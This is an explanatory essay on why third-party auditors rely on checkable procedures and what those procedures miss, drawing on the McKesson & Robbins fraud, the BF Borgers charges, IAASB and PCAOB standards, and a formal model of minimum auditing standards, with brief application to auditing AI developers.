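# Why third-party auditors use checkable procedures, and what those procedures fail to reveal

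## What a third-party audit does, and what makes its procedures checkable or informative

A third-party audit is an outsider's examination of one party for other people who rely on the result. The most familiar kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. An accounting firm examines the books and publishes an opinion, which shareholders and lenders who will never see the books use to decide how far to trust the company's figures. Outsiders also examine organic food producers, toys and nursing homes, and a few have recently begun to examine companies that build artificial intelligence (AI).

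Audits are conventionally classified by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that a supplier has kept to a contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent examiner typically applies standards set in advance. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which compares audit systems across industries, sets out this classification and notes that a consultant whom a company hires and pays may be called a "third party" and still not count as external oversight.

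*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers examinations of matters other than past accounts. It requires at least three separate parties. The responsible party, or auditee, answers for whatever is under examination. The practitioner, or auditor, examines it. The intended users are the people the auditor expects to use the report. The auditee can be one of those users but never the only one, and the auditor may be unable to identify all the others, since anyone may read a public report. The auditor provides assurance, a conclusion meant to raise the users' confidence in a claim. Accountants also sell a simpler service, agreed-upon procedures, in which they perform listed steps and report the factual results without an opinion.

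The intended users of an AI audit include customers, policymakers, investors and insurers, who all need to know whether the safeguards a developer has promised exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more information would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes that outside auditors with deep access to non-public information confirm the developer's specific claims and measure its systems and practices against standards.

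### What the reader of a clean report cannot see

A reader who cannot check a company cannot easily check its auditor either. A clean report, meaning one that found no problem, reads much the same whether the auditor searched thoroughly or hardly looked. IAASB (2021) acknowledges in its framework for audit quality that an audit does its job only if users are confident that the auditor worked to a suitable standard, and that no definition of audit quality is universally recognized.

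The accounting firm BF Borgers is an extreme case. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), charged the firm and its owner with failures affecting more than 1,500 company filings. According to its order, staff copied workpapers (the file of what an auditor did and found) from earlier engagements, changed the dates and passed them off as current. The workpapers recorded planning meetings that never took place and approvals by two reviewers who had not reviewed the work. More than 500 filings included audit reports that falsely stated the audits complied with professional standards. The firm and its owner paid a total of $14 million in penalties and settled without admitting or denying the findings. Investors who read those reports saw the same assurance of compliance that a careful auditor would have given.

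An auditor can issue a clean report on thin evidence without fabricating anything. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of US listed companies, reviews a selection of audit files and counts the audits in which the firm, when it issued its opinion, "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence" to support it (PCAOB, *2025 inspection report on KPMG LLP*, 2026). Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025) put the share of inspected audits with this failing, across all inspected firms, at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The share among all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose files largely by risk (Ho and Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, 2026). Such a finding is about the auditor's evidence, and the accounts themselves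 may have been right. But in each case the firm had already signed an opinion, and readers could not have known from the opinion that the evidence was insufficient.

An inspector can open audit files that the reader cannot, but the reader then has to trust the inspector. At the four largest firms, the rate of deficient audits fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in the 2025 inspections. Ho and Flook report that EY, one of the four, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, leans towards a different explanation, that the regulator has grown lax under political pressure. The post acknowledges that any answer is speculative because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the published figures whether the audits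 improved or the inspections became less strict.

### Verifiability and informativeness

Audit standards deal with this problem partly by requiring work that somebody else can check. A procedure is checkable if the auditor specifies and records it well enough that another competent person could confirm that the auditor did it, and would reach the same finding by repeating it. Both conditions matter. The BF Borgers files recorded meetings and approvals, but a reviewer who tried to redo the work would have been more likely to notice that nobody had done it than one who only read the files.

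A finding is verifiable to the extent that people other than the auditor can confirm it. Those people are rarely the final readers. For reports on firms that run payroll and similar services for other companies, the IAASB requires records detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand the work. A shareholder benefits from those records only because such an auditor might examine them.

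A finding is informative to the extent that it should change a reader's belief about the question that matters, such as whether the accounts are right or an AI system is safe. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting the finding if there is a defect divided by the chance of getting it if there is none. A ratio of 1 means the finding was equally likely either way, so the reader has learned nothing. A ratio well above 1 should raise suspicion, and one close to zero should lower it.

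To use the ratio, the reader multiplies the odds they held before by it. Suppose that one warehouse in five is missing stock, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a recount reports full shelves in 5% of the warehouses with missing stock (the counters slip up) and in 95% of those without. These figures are invented for illustration. After a report of full shelves, the odds that stock is missing are

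1/4 × (0.05 / 0.95) = 1/76

and the probability has dropped from 20% to a little over 1%.

The 5% in that line corresponds closely to what the IAASB calls "engagement risk", the risk that the practitioner expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. An auditor who offers "reasonable assurance" must reduce this risk to an acceptably low level, while one who offers "limited assurance" may leave it higher. The definitions don't set a number for either, and the reader of a particular report doesn't know what level the auditor achieved. If an auditor signs everything, a clean report is equally likely with or without a defect, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the report deserves no weight.

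Anyone who computes a likelihood ratio for a procedure assumes that the auditor carried it out competently and reported it honestly. Outsiders have to take less of this on trust when they can verify the finding, which is how a checkable procedure creates trust. How much the procedure could reveal, even if the best auditor carried it out, is a separate question.

How informative a procedure is also depends on the reader's question. A recount is excellent evidence that the stock exists but poor evidence that anyone will buy it at the price in the books. The IAASB gives the example of measuring customer satisfaction, which could be done by counting the complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction or by counting repeat purchases in the three months after the first. Other people could repeat either count, but the two may give different pictures, and a dissatisfied customer with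 nowhere else to shop will keep buying. For this reason the standard lists reliability (different practitioners get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances) separately from relevance (the result helps users decide). It leaves the weight of each in a given case to professional judgement, which is the auditor's own choice of what to examine and how to weigh it. That choice rests partly on knowledge that nobody can write into a rule.

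### Hard and soft information

Economists who study lending draw a related distinction between hard and soft information. Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, describe hard information as quantitative, easy to store and able to be passed on impersonally, with content that does not depend on how it was collected. For audits, the most important of these properties is that hard information can be passed on intact. Its holder can show it to others, who can then confirm it, whereas soft information rests on the holder's word.

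A bank statement is hard information because outsiders can verify it. An auditor's impression that the finance director was evasive is soft information, even when recorded in the file, because the record proves only that the auditor had the impression. Checkable procedures produce hard information. Professional judgement can use both kinds, which is a large part of its value but also makes it difficult for outsiders to review.

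### Independence in fact and in appearance

Readers have to take some of an auditor's work on trust, so they will want to know whether the auditor is independent, meaning free from ties to the auditee that could bias what the auditor looks for or reports. The accountants' code of ethics distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence in fact, which the profession calls independence of mind, is a state of mind free from influence. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, explains that an impartial observer must also be able to see the auditor as independent. The test for this second kind, independence in appearance, is whether a reasonable and informed third party would consider the auditor independent. The guide lists threats to independence that include self-interest, familiarity with the auditee, intimidation, and having to review one's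 own earlier work.

Independence in fact is soft information, because nobody else can inspect an auditor's state of mind, and auditors may be mistaken about their own. Fees, shareholdings and previous jobs are hard information, so rules on independence mostly govern those. They are an indirect guide, since an auditor with no ties to the auditee may be timid or gullible, and one whom the auditee pays may be scrupulous. The auditee can also influence the published result without affecting the auditor's judgment. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which commissioned an audit from a consultancy whose work then reached the public through HireVue. Ties and access can also come together, as with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff.

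### Four combinations

Verifiability and informativeness are separate qualities, and a finding can have either one without the other.

Recounting stock is both checkable and informative. Two people who count the same pallets on the same evening should get the same number, and if a tenth of the pallets are missing, the count will almost certainly not match the company's records. The auditor needs little reputation to be believed, because anyone who doubts the result can count the pallets too.

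An auditor can easily confirm that an AI company has a written safety policy by asking for the document and checking its date and signature. But careless companies have policies too. If, for illustration, 95% of careless companies and 99% of careful ones have a policy, a careless company is about 0.96 times as likely as a careful one to have one, so the confirmation should hardly change a reader's opinion of the company. Finding no policy would be more informative, because on the same figures a careless company is five times as likely to lack one. Accountants recognise this limitation in the "type 1" report on a service company's internal controls, which covers whether the controls are suitably designed. The IAASB warns that a good result does not, of itself, provide any assurance that the controls achieved their objectives, because the auditor has obtained no assurance about how they operated.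 A "type 2" report covers their operation over a period.

Evidence can also be informative but hard to check. Suppose an experienced engineer on the audit team spends three weeks among the developers and comes away sure that one group hides bad news from its managers. Perhaps people glance at the team leader before they answer, or every story about a failed test ends too neatly. If the engineer has good instincts, this sense will arise much more often around groups that hide things than around candid ones. Yet nobody else can confirm it. A second engineer might notice nothing, and the company will say that the first one misread a shy team. The IAASB standard rules out vague descriptions of expectations and judgements of an individual's experiences as criteria, so the impression cannot by itself support a formal conclusion. But auditors have a duty to stay alert for circumstances that call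 for extra procedures, and the engineer could go on to compare the raw test logs with the summaries that managers received. A discrepancy there would be hard information, though the engineer might never have looked for it without the hunch.

Some findings are neither checkable nor informative. For example, a visitor might take a one-hour tour arranged by the company and report that the staff seemed committed to safety. No one can confirm that impression, and a company with bad practices could have arranged the same tour.

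A procedure can be both checkable and informative, as the recount is. But there are two reasons to expect these qualities to conflict. A procedure that another person can repeat needs a specification, which leaves out whatever an experienced auditor knows but cannot put into words. And an auditee that learns the specification in advance can prepare for exactly those steps. The claim to test is therefore that making an audit easier to check often, but not always, makes it less informative about the question that matters.

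## How checkable procedures hold an auditor to account

A standard-setter can hold auditors accountable for work nobody watched by specifying a procedure in advance and requiring a written record. An inspector, a court or a second auditor can later compare that record with the standard.

To check that a company's recorded sales really happened, the auditor picks some invoices and looks for the matching shipping papers. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the documentation standard for audits of US listed companies, shows how to record such a sample, using the example of every 40th sales invoice from October to December, starting with number 452. If the company numbers its invoices consecutively, anyone who reads that record knows that the sample also included numbers 492 and 532, and can see whether the audit file covers them. With access to the company's papers, they could also redo the comparison, which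 is called re-performance.

The inspector needs a specific standard as well as the record. If the rules required only a thorough audit, an inspector who thought the sample was too small would be disputing the opinion of an auditor who knew the company better. When the rules require the auditor to attend the stock count, the dispute is mostly about whether anybody went, so an inspector who knows much less about the company can still win it.

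Supervisors in the audit firm review the audit file. The PCAOB's inspectors may also review it, as may a successor who takes over the client, advisers to the company's audit committee, or representatives of a party to a takeover. Courts may need it too. In negligence cases, judges have accepted the profession's own standards as a measure of the care an auditor owed.

### What the auditor must write down

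The US standard's test for audit records is much the same as the IAASB's. The file must contain enough information for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, their timing and extent, the evidence and the conclusions, and to determine who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An amended version of the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026, but the test is older, and the Federal Register (2004) printed it in the same words.

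The PCAOB adapted its experienced-auditor standard from government auditing. An appendix to the PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) explains that reviewers from the US General Accounting Office had long examined government audits in which they had taken no part, so they needed files that someone outside the audit could follow. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of listed companies would also face outside inspectors. Some commenters on the draft objected that only a partner with many years' experience could understand everything in an audit file. The board responded by defining an experienced auditor more closely, as someone who has a reasonable understanding of audit work and has studied the company's industry and the accounting and auditing issues relevant to that industry.

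The draft also contained a harsher rule, adapted from Californian law. If the file had no record of a procedure, reviewers were to presume that the auditor had not done it, unless the auditor could show otherwise. Commenters worried that courts would adopt the presumption, and the board removed the phrase but kept much of its effect. When a gap in the file suggests that work was not done, the auditor has to show with "persuasive other evidence" that it was, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. A checklist of planned steps, which staff initial as they go, is generally not enough either, because the board wanted further papers to support the initials.

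Deadlines help keep auditors from altering the record later to make their work look better. The auditor must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing the report (the 2004 version of the rule allowed 45) and keep it for seven years. Once the 14 days are up, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a paper must record the date, their name and the reason. These rules do little against a firm that fabricates its file from the start, as BF Borgers did.

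The test requires that the outside auditor be able to understand the conclusion, but not that they agree with it. This hardly matters for the invoice sample, because anyone who understands the entry can repeat the comparison and should get the same result. It matters a great deal for an estimate, such as how much of a bank's lending won't be repaid. Two auditors might read the same well-kept file and reach different figures, and the file would still pass. The PCAOB asks for more documentation where the work involves more judgement, so the reviewer at least has more reasoning to criticise.

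Some of that reasoning is never recorded in the file. Auditors need not write down every conversation or provisional conclusion, because commenters persuaded the board that requiring this would be costly and might add volume without improving quality. They do have to keep evidence that contradicts their final view on a significant matter, and record disagreements within the team over final conclusions. An inspector can therefore often see what the auditor concluded and what evidence or objections weighed against it, but less often what first made the auditor suspicious.

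### McKesson and Robbins

Before 1939, American auditors did not have to look at a client's inventory or write to its customers. Some did, usually by arrangement with the client or because the case seemed to call for it. TIME's *After McKesson's* described the functions of the country's 17,000 certified public accountants as "virtually unregulated by law".

McKesson & Robbins was a drug company whose president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica. Its balance sheet for the end of 1937 included $44.3 million of stock and $25.8 million owed by customers. In a March 1939 statement of the undisputed facts, the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, told its members that about $10 million of the stock and $9 million of the customer debts did not exist. Henselmann and Hofmann, in *Case 1*, put the fictitious items at more than 20% of the company's stated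 assets.

The false entries all concerned crude drugs. On paper, the company bought them from five Canadian suppliers and sold them abroad through an agent, W. W. Smith & Co., while a Canadian finance house, Manning & Company, collected the money. All seven businesses were dummies. According to allegations at the time, Coster ran the scheme with two brothers who worked at the company under assumed names, as assistant treasurer and head of the stock department, and another brother who worked from outside.

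The auditors, from Price Waterhouse, spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit. They testified that they had compared the stock sheets with the company's running stock records, and the prices with purchase invoices, trade journals and later sales. Company officials had signed certificates of the quantity and condition of the stock. The auditors also checked entries behind more than 700 balances owed by customers against invoices and shipping papers, and saw that large payments had come in after the year end. TIME's *Price, Water-house Pays* said Coster kept the department's records "in A-1 shape". When the news broke, a Price Waterhouse man called it "the best-run department in the business". But the conspirators had supplied false papers at every stage.

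The auditors could have made two checks that didn't rely on those papers. They could have inspected the drugs, which were supposedly in Bridgeport, Connecticut, until the end of 1934. They could also have written to the customers to ask what they owed, but nobody did. The auditors had raised this with the president, who asked them not to do it. They also thought it unnecessary, since the foreign accounts seemed to be paying well and W. W. Smith had supposedly guaranteed them against losses of up to $900,000. Even if the guarantee had been real, it would have covered only about a tenth of the fictitious debts.

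The SEC ordered hearings on 29 December 1938. Its lawyers' questions included whether auditors should be required to spot-check stock and confirm some debts directly. The Institute's council adopted new procedures for the profession on 9 May 1939 and revised them in September, before the SEC (1940) issued its findings.

The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) reprints the new rules. If stock is a material factor, the auditor or a representative must attend the stock count, where this is "practicable and reasonable", and judge how far to rely on the company's methods and records. If customers owe a significant part of the company's assets, the auditor must write to debtors to confirm what they owe, again where this is practicable and reasonable. The Institute left the auditor to decide how many debtors to contact, when, and by what method.

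After 1939, an audit file with no record of a stock count was visibly incomplete. Under later US standards, an auditor who gives an opinion without observing the stock bears the burden of justifying that opinion. The rule probably also made it easier for auditors to refuse clients' requests. If a company president asks an auditor not to write to customers, the auditor can answer that the letters are generally accepted procedure, not an optional step, and refuse without accusing him of anything.

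The new rules might not have exposed McKesson's fraud in its final years. From 1935 the five suppliers supposedly held the drugs themselves, and the 1939 rules accept written confirmation from an outside custodian. Price Waterhouse had received such confirmations by post, all apparently forged. For larger amounts the rules add "supplementary inquiries", but they don't specify what to ask. Letters to customers would have been harder to get around, because the conspirators would have had to reply on behalf of hundreds of invented accounts.

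### Why standards govern the work instead of the result

W. Robert Knechel, an accounting scholar, argues in *Do Auditing Standards Matter?* (2013) that standards regulate the process of an audit because nobody can observe its outcome. A careless auditor will still give a correct opinion if the accounts are honest, and if they are false, the mistake may go unnoticed for years, as at McKesson, where the fictitious assets had grown gradually. An inspector who waited to see whether opinions turned out right would catch few careless auditors and would catch them late.

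Knechel concludes that standards matter most when an auditor is tempted to do too little. A rule that requires attending the stock count changes nothing for an auditor who would have attended anyway. But many audits have a fee agreed in advance, so each extra hour of work reduces the firm's profit, while the benefit goes to investors.

Some invented figures make the temptation concrete. Suppose that skipping a stock count saves the firm $20,000. There is a 1% chance that stock is missing and that the truth comes out, which would cost the firm $1 million. The expected cost of skipping is then

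0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

and a firm that cares only about money skips the count. Now add an inspector who opens one file in ten and imposes a penalty of $150,000 if there is no record of the count. The expected cost rises to

$10,000 + 0.1 × $150,000 = $25,000

and it becomes cheaper to do the work. The inspector in this example never needs to know whether any stock was missing. That is the great advantage of policing the process, and it is also a weakness, because the penalty depends only on what the inspector can see. A firm could avoid it by sending a trainee who counts the nearest pallets and goes home. A standard-setter can reply with more detailed requirements, but these also bind diligent auditors who had a better use for the time, a conflict that the accounting theorists Pingyang Gao and Gaoqing Zhang have modelled formally.

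McKesson fits only part of Knechel's argument. Investors could not observe the quality of the audits, and nobody discovered the failure until the fraud collapsed. But the auditors worked 21,000 hours, which does not look like shirking. They spent that time mainly comparing documents with one another, as was customary in the profession. In this case, the rule mainly spread two useful checks to auditors who had sincerely thought them unnecessary.

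### Rules as an answer to distrust

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that experts adopt fixed rules and standard calculations mainly when outsiders distrust them. A profession that is secure in its standing prefers to rely on its members' judgement, but one that faces powerful critics needs decisions that don't seem to depend on who made them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, one of his cases, developed formal comparisons of costs and benefits as rival agencies and hostile interests challenged its dams and waterways. Britain's Victorian actuaries, by contrast, resisted pressure for uniform rules, arguing that their work called for expert judgement.

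The events of 1939 support him quite well. Accountants were used to obscurity, and Henselmann and Hofmann quote an editorial from the profession's journal that February about the shock of finding their methods in sensational headlines. The Institute's committee maintained that the old methods had "with very few exceptions proved sufficient", and gave "public interest and discussion in the press" as the reason for considering an extension. It also warned that the extra work would cost businesses money. If the profession had simply discovered a better technique, it would probably have introduced it differently.

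Similarly, in 2004 the PCAOB, which Congress created after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, replaced the US standard on audit documentation. The new standard omitted a sentence that had left the quantity, type and content of the record to the auditor's professional judgement, and it changed the duty to document from "should" to "must". Commenters complained that the draft no longer allowed for judgement. The board replied that auditors exercise judgement in nearly every aspect of an audit, and that nothing in the standard prevents them from doing so.

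Porter's thesis concerns why rules appear, and a rule that began as a response to bad publicity can still be a good one, as with the rule that auditors attend the stock count. But if distrust drives a profession towards rules, the profession will tend to choose steps that satisfy a suspicious outsider, and these may not be the steps that find the most problems. The 1939 rules only partly replaced auditors' judgment, since auditors still decided how much to test.

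### Agreed-upon procedures

Practitioners who perform agreed-upon procedures have hardly any such control. The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) governs these engagements and makes them about as checkable as any the profession performs.

The practitioner first agrees on a list of steps with the engaging party, who orders the work, and later reports each step with its result. The IAASB requires that findings be "capable of being objectively verified", meaning that different practitioners who perform the same steps should get equivalent results. To meet this requirement, the standard restricts the wording. "Compare", "trace", "recalculate" and "observe" may be acceptable, but "evaluate" and "test" are too imprecise unless the practitioner specifies the nature and extent of the work. Words such as "material" and "significant" can be read in different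 ways. The standard's example of a step that would probably fail is "review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable", because readers will differ over what is reasonable.

In a model report included in the standard, the practitioner obtains a list of 125 contracts from management, identifies the 37 worth more than $25,000, and checks whether at least three approved contractors bid for each. One contract, worth $65,000, had no bidding. The practitioner reports this along with management's explanation that it was an emergency, but does not comment on whether the explanation is valid. The practitioner then compares the price in each of the 37 contracts with the amount paid and finds differences in 26, which management attributes to a 1% rise in sales tax. In a second version, the parties had agreed to ignore differences of up to $100, and this comparison produces no exceptions.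 The practitioner cannot decide afterwards which differences deserve attention, so the parties have to settle that when they write the procedure.

The practitioner still uses professional judgement when deciding whether to accept the job and what to do if signs of fraud turn up along the way. The IAASB explains that the need for judgement is limited while performing the steps, because the parties have agreed on them and anyone competent should get the same results.

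The engaging party still has to judge whether the procedures are enough and must acknowledge that they are appropriate for the purpose. In the report, the practitioner "makes no representation" on this point and states that additional procedures might have brought other matters to light. A practitioner who learns that the procedures are inappropriate, for instance because somebody chose them to bias readers, must turn down the work. But the engaging party can be the auditee. In one of the IAASB's illustrations, a company that answers to a regulator orders the procedures on itself and acknowledges that they are appropriate, while the regulator is only the intended user. The practitioner may ask the regulator to acknowledge the procedures too, and the regulator would do well to read them before the findings.

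The rules on independence are also lighter. The international ethics code has no independence requirements for agreed-upon procedures, although a law or contract may impose some, and the report must state which situation applies. The practitioner must still be objective. The lighter rules make some sense because a biased practitioner has little room to distort a finding that anybody could reproduce. But reproducibility protects much less against bias in choosing the steps. A practitioner who depends on a client's fees may be slow to suggest a step that would embarrass the client, and repeating the agreed steps won't reveal the omission.

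### One loan covenant, checked three ways

In an assurance engagement, the auditor chooses the procedures and draws the conclusion. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor states the conclusion positively, for example that in their opinion the company has complied in all material respects. For "limited assurance", the auditor states it negatively, reporting that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the company has not complied. The auditor does less work for limited assurance, so it allows a higher risk of error.

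Suppose a bank lends to a chain of bakeries under a covenant that the chain's debt at each year end must be no more than three times its yearly earnings. The loan agreement lets the chain leave one-off costs out of earnings. This year the chain leaves out $1.2 million that it spent on closing shops, and reports debt of $29 million and earnings of $10 million, a ratio of 2.9. If closing shops is an ordinary cost of this business, earnings were $8.8 million and the ratio was 3.3, which breaches the covenant.

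Under agreed-upon procedures, the practitioner might trace the debt to the company's ledger and the lenders' statements, trace the earnings and each excluded cost to the ledger, and recalculate the ratio. Everything agrees, so the practitioner reports a ratio of 2.9 with no exceptions, and a second practitioner would get the same number. No step tests whether the closures were really one-off, and the bank could not add a step to "determine whether the exclusions are reasonable", for the reason the IAASB gives about cost allocations. But it could ask the practitioner to list every shop closure that the company had excluded in the previous three years. If there were some every year, that finding would be both checkable and highly informative, but the bank would get it only if someone there had thought of the question beforehand.

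An auditor who provides limited assurance could discover that the company closes shops every year even if the bank hadn't thought to check. The auditor would mostly question management and compare the figures with earlier years, and either step could reveal the closures. Under the IAASB's ISAE 3000, an auditor who learns of something that suggests a material misstatement must do more work until able to reach a conclusion, and could not just report the arithmetic and leave the bank to find the problem. But a less curious auditor might accept the finance director's first answer and truthfully report that nothing had come to light.

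To give reasonable assurance, the auditor would go further, perhaps by reading the board papers behind the closures, working out what the loan agreement meant by "one-off", and writing to other lenders in case the company had left out some debt. The bank then receives an opinion on whether the borrower complied, which is what it asked. Provided the auditor is good, this opinion is more useful to the bank than a recalculated ratio, but it is also harder to check. Another auditor could reread the papers and redo the sums, and might still decide that the closures were not one-off because the bakery chain closes a few shops every year.

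The bank's protection in each case depends on somebody choosing the right steps, and documentation does little to guarantee that. Suppose the company also owes $4 million under an arrangement that it records as ordinary supplier bills but that counts as debt under the loan agreement. The true ratio is then 3.3 even if the closures were one-off. A practitioner who followed the agreed steps would have traced every reported figure correctly, and an inspector reviewing the file would find every step complete. Neither would find the $4 million, because no step was designed to look for unreported debt. An auditor giving reasonable assurance should look for it, but could write to the wrong lenders and leave a file that looks just as complete.

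In its McKesson hearings, the SEC examined separately how far the auditors had followed generally accepted procedures and whether those procedures were adequate to ensure reliable accounts. A complete audit file would have provided much of the evidence on whether the auditors followed the procedures, but it could not have shown that the procedures were adequate. The profession changed them only after somebody had found that the drugs did not exist.

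## What is lost when the auditor's judgement is restricted

An auditor who was free to choose the steps might have found the bakery chain's unreported $4 million, but the bank would have had to take more of that auditor's work on trust. Invented figures can illustrate how often auditors would have to be dishonest before a fixed test became the better choice.

Suppose that 20% of companies have a serious defect. A fixed test catches 40% of the defects, and an honest auditor with a free hand catches 80%. Both raise a false alarm at 5% of sound companies. After a clean report from the fixed test, the chance that the company has a defect is

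(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 13.6%

and after a clean report from the honest free auditor it is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 5%

Now suppose that the auditee has captured the free auditor with probability c, perhaps through fees or friendship, and that a captured auditor always reports clean. The free auditor then passes a defective company with probability 0.2 + 0.8c and a sound one with probability 0.95 + 0.05c. A clean report from this auditor is worth the same as one from the fixed test when

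(0.2 + 0.8c) / (0.95 + 0.05c) = 0.6 / 0.95

which gives a c of about 0.52. On these figures, free judgement tells the reader more unless companies have captured over half the auditors. Even if they have captured one in five, a clean report leaves an 8.6% chance of a defect, well below the 13.6% from the fixed test.

That tolerance for capture depends on free judgement catching twice as many defects as the fixed test. If the fixed test caught 70% of defects, the break-even point would fall to about 0.13. It also depends on sound and defective companies being equally likely to have a captured auditor, but a company with something to hide has more reason to look for one. Suppose 30% of auditors are captured, but they audit 60% of the defective companies. A clean report from an auditor using free judgement then leaves a 15% chance of a defect, which is worse than the fixed test, even though the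 overall capture rate is far below 0.52.

Readers may also disagree about c. After a free auditor's clean report, a reader who puts c at 0.1 will conclude that the chance of a defect is 6.8%, while one who puts it at 0.9 will conclude that it is 18.8%, hardly changed by the audit. Both would accept 13.6% from the fixed test if they could repeat it or trusted somebody who had. A fixed test can therefore be better when the report has to convince people who distrust the auditor, even if free judgement would find more defects. This fits Porter's thesis that experts adopt rules when outsiders distrust them.

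### How a stricter minimum affects expertise

The example assumes the free auditor is already skilled, but auditors have to acquire that skill, and they may not bother if the rules leave them little chance to use it. Gao and Zhang (2019) modelled this problem mathematically in *Auditing standards, professional judgment, and audit quality*. Their 2017 working paper of the same title gives the details.

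In the model, a company plans to invest in a project that will fail with probability p. The auditor chooses an audit level, a, between 0 (no work) and 1. A good project always gets a clean report. A bad one gets a clean report with probability

γ(1 − a)

where γ (gamma) is the risk in that particular audit. If γ is 0.8 and the auditor does no work, a bad project has an 80% chance of slipping through. More work reduces the chance of a miss, and does so fastest where γ is high, but each extra unit of work costs more than the last.

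The law is supposed to make auditors repay the investment if they pass a bad project, but this happens only with probability s. Auditors learn whether they would have to pay before they decide how much work to do. Those who would have to pay do the amount of work that is best for society, because they bear the whole loss from a mistake. The others do none. Gao and Zhang call the two groups "good" and "bad" auditors, but "careful" and "careless" describe their behaviour better, because the groups differ in their legal exposure on one job and not in their character.

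A standard-setter can respond by requiring the amount of audit work, a, to be at least some minimum, Q. Careless auditors then do exactly Q. Careful auditors already do more than Q in risky audits, so they change nothing there, but in safe audits they have to do more work than they think worthwhile.

Expertise in this model is knowledge of γ. Auditors pay for expertise in advance, and the more they buy, the more likely they are to discover how risky a given audit is. The standard-setter can't make Q depend on what they discover, because it is soft information. Knowing the risk is useful only if the auditor can act on it, by doing less in safe audits and more in risky ones. A higher minimum rules out doing less, so expertise is worth less and auditors buy less of it.

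An example with invented numbers that follow the model's rules shows how this can reduce quality. Suppose that γ is 0.2 in half of all audits and 0.8 in the other half, and that costs make the best audit level equal to γ. An expert audits at level 0.2 in the safe cases and 0.8 in the risky ones, and misses 16% of bad projects. A careful auditor who can't tell the cases apart audits at level 0.5 every time and misses 25%, though both do the same amount of work on average. Suppose also that 90% of auditors are careful, and that 80% of those are experts when there is no minimum.

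| Minimum Q | Careful auditors who are experts | Bad projects missed by careless auditors | Bad projects missed by careful auditors | Bad projects missed overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 17.8% | 21.0% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 35% | 17.4% | 19.2% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 25% | 20.2% | 20.7% |

Raising the minimum from 0 to 0.3 mostly affects the careless auditors, and overall quality improves. At 0.5, an expert has to do as much work in a safe audit as someone who knows nothing about the risk, so expertise helps only in the risky half of audits. This halves its value, and in this example auditors acquire half as much of it. Careless auditors miss fewer bad projects than at 0.3, but the careful majority miss more, and overall quality falls.

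This loss takes time to appear. If the minimum rose to 0.5 while 80% of careful auditors were still experts, the share of bad projects missed would first drop to 16.4%, then rise to 20.7% as expertise declined. Gao and Zhang prove that a stricter minimum always improves audit quality while expertise is fixed, but can reduce it once auditors adjust. Audit fees rise in both cases. Society can be worse off even in the short run, because careful auditors spend time on safe audits that hardly need it.

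Gao and Zhang draw two warnings from this delay. Researchers who study a new standard soon after its introduction will tend to overstate its benefits. A regulator who cares mainly about the next few years will tend to make the rules too strict, because tightening them beyond the long-run optimum can still bring a temporary gain.

The best minimum is stricter when more auditors are careless. If only half the auditors in the example were careful, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.5 would reduce the share of bad projects missed from 35.5% to 23.7%, despite the loss of expertise. The best minimum is also stricter for simple tasks, where γ varies little and knowing it helps little. If γ is the same in every audit, a moderate minimum restrains careless auditors without constraining careful ones.

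Competition between auditors also favours a stricter minimum. Auditors pay for their expertise before they negotiate a fee, so they can recover the cost only through their share of the value that a better audit creates. In a competitive market, auditors have little bargaining power and their share is small. They therefore acquire little expertise, and a strict standard causes less of it to be lost. For the same reason, the best minimum is stricter when expertise is expensive to acquire.

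Gao and Zhang's model supports only a limited claim about how rules reduce auditors' expertise. They note that a minimum standard may not discourage other kinds of expertise, such as the ability to count stock quickly. They also assume that auditors obey the standard and that careless auditors honestly report what they find. In this model, a minimum standard therefore makes careless auditors do more work, but it does not address auditors' capture by their clients.

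In another respect, the model probably understates the harm that rules can do. It treats Q as an amount of work and assumes that more work always makes a miss less likely. A real standard often requires a specific step, which may be useless for a particular client. If the fee is fixed, an auditor may drop a useful step to make time for the useless one. Quality could then fall immediately, even while auditors still had all their expertise.

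### AS 2 and AS 5

Gao and Zhang's main real-world example is Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), which the PCAOB issued in 2004 for audits of companies' internal controls over financial reporting, such as requiring a second person to approve large payments. AS 2 required an unprecedented amount of detailed testing, much of which many auditors considered unnecessary. It also required auditors to evaluate management's evaluation of the controls. The SEC (2007) expected that removing this requirement would stop auditors from making companies do needless work.

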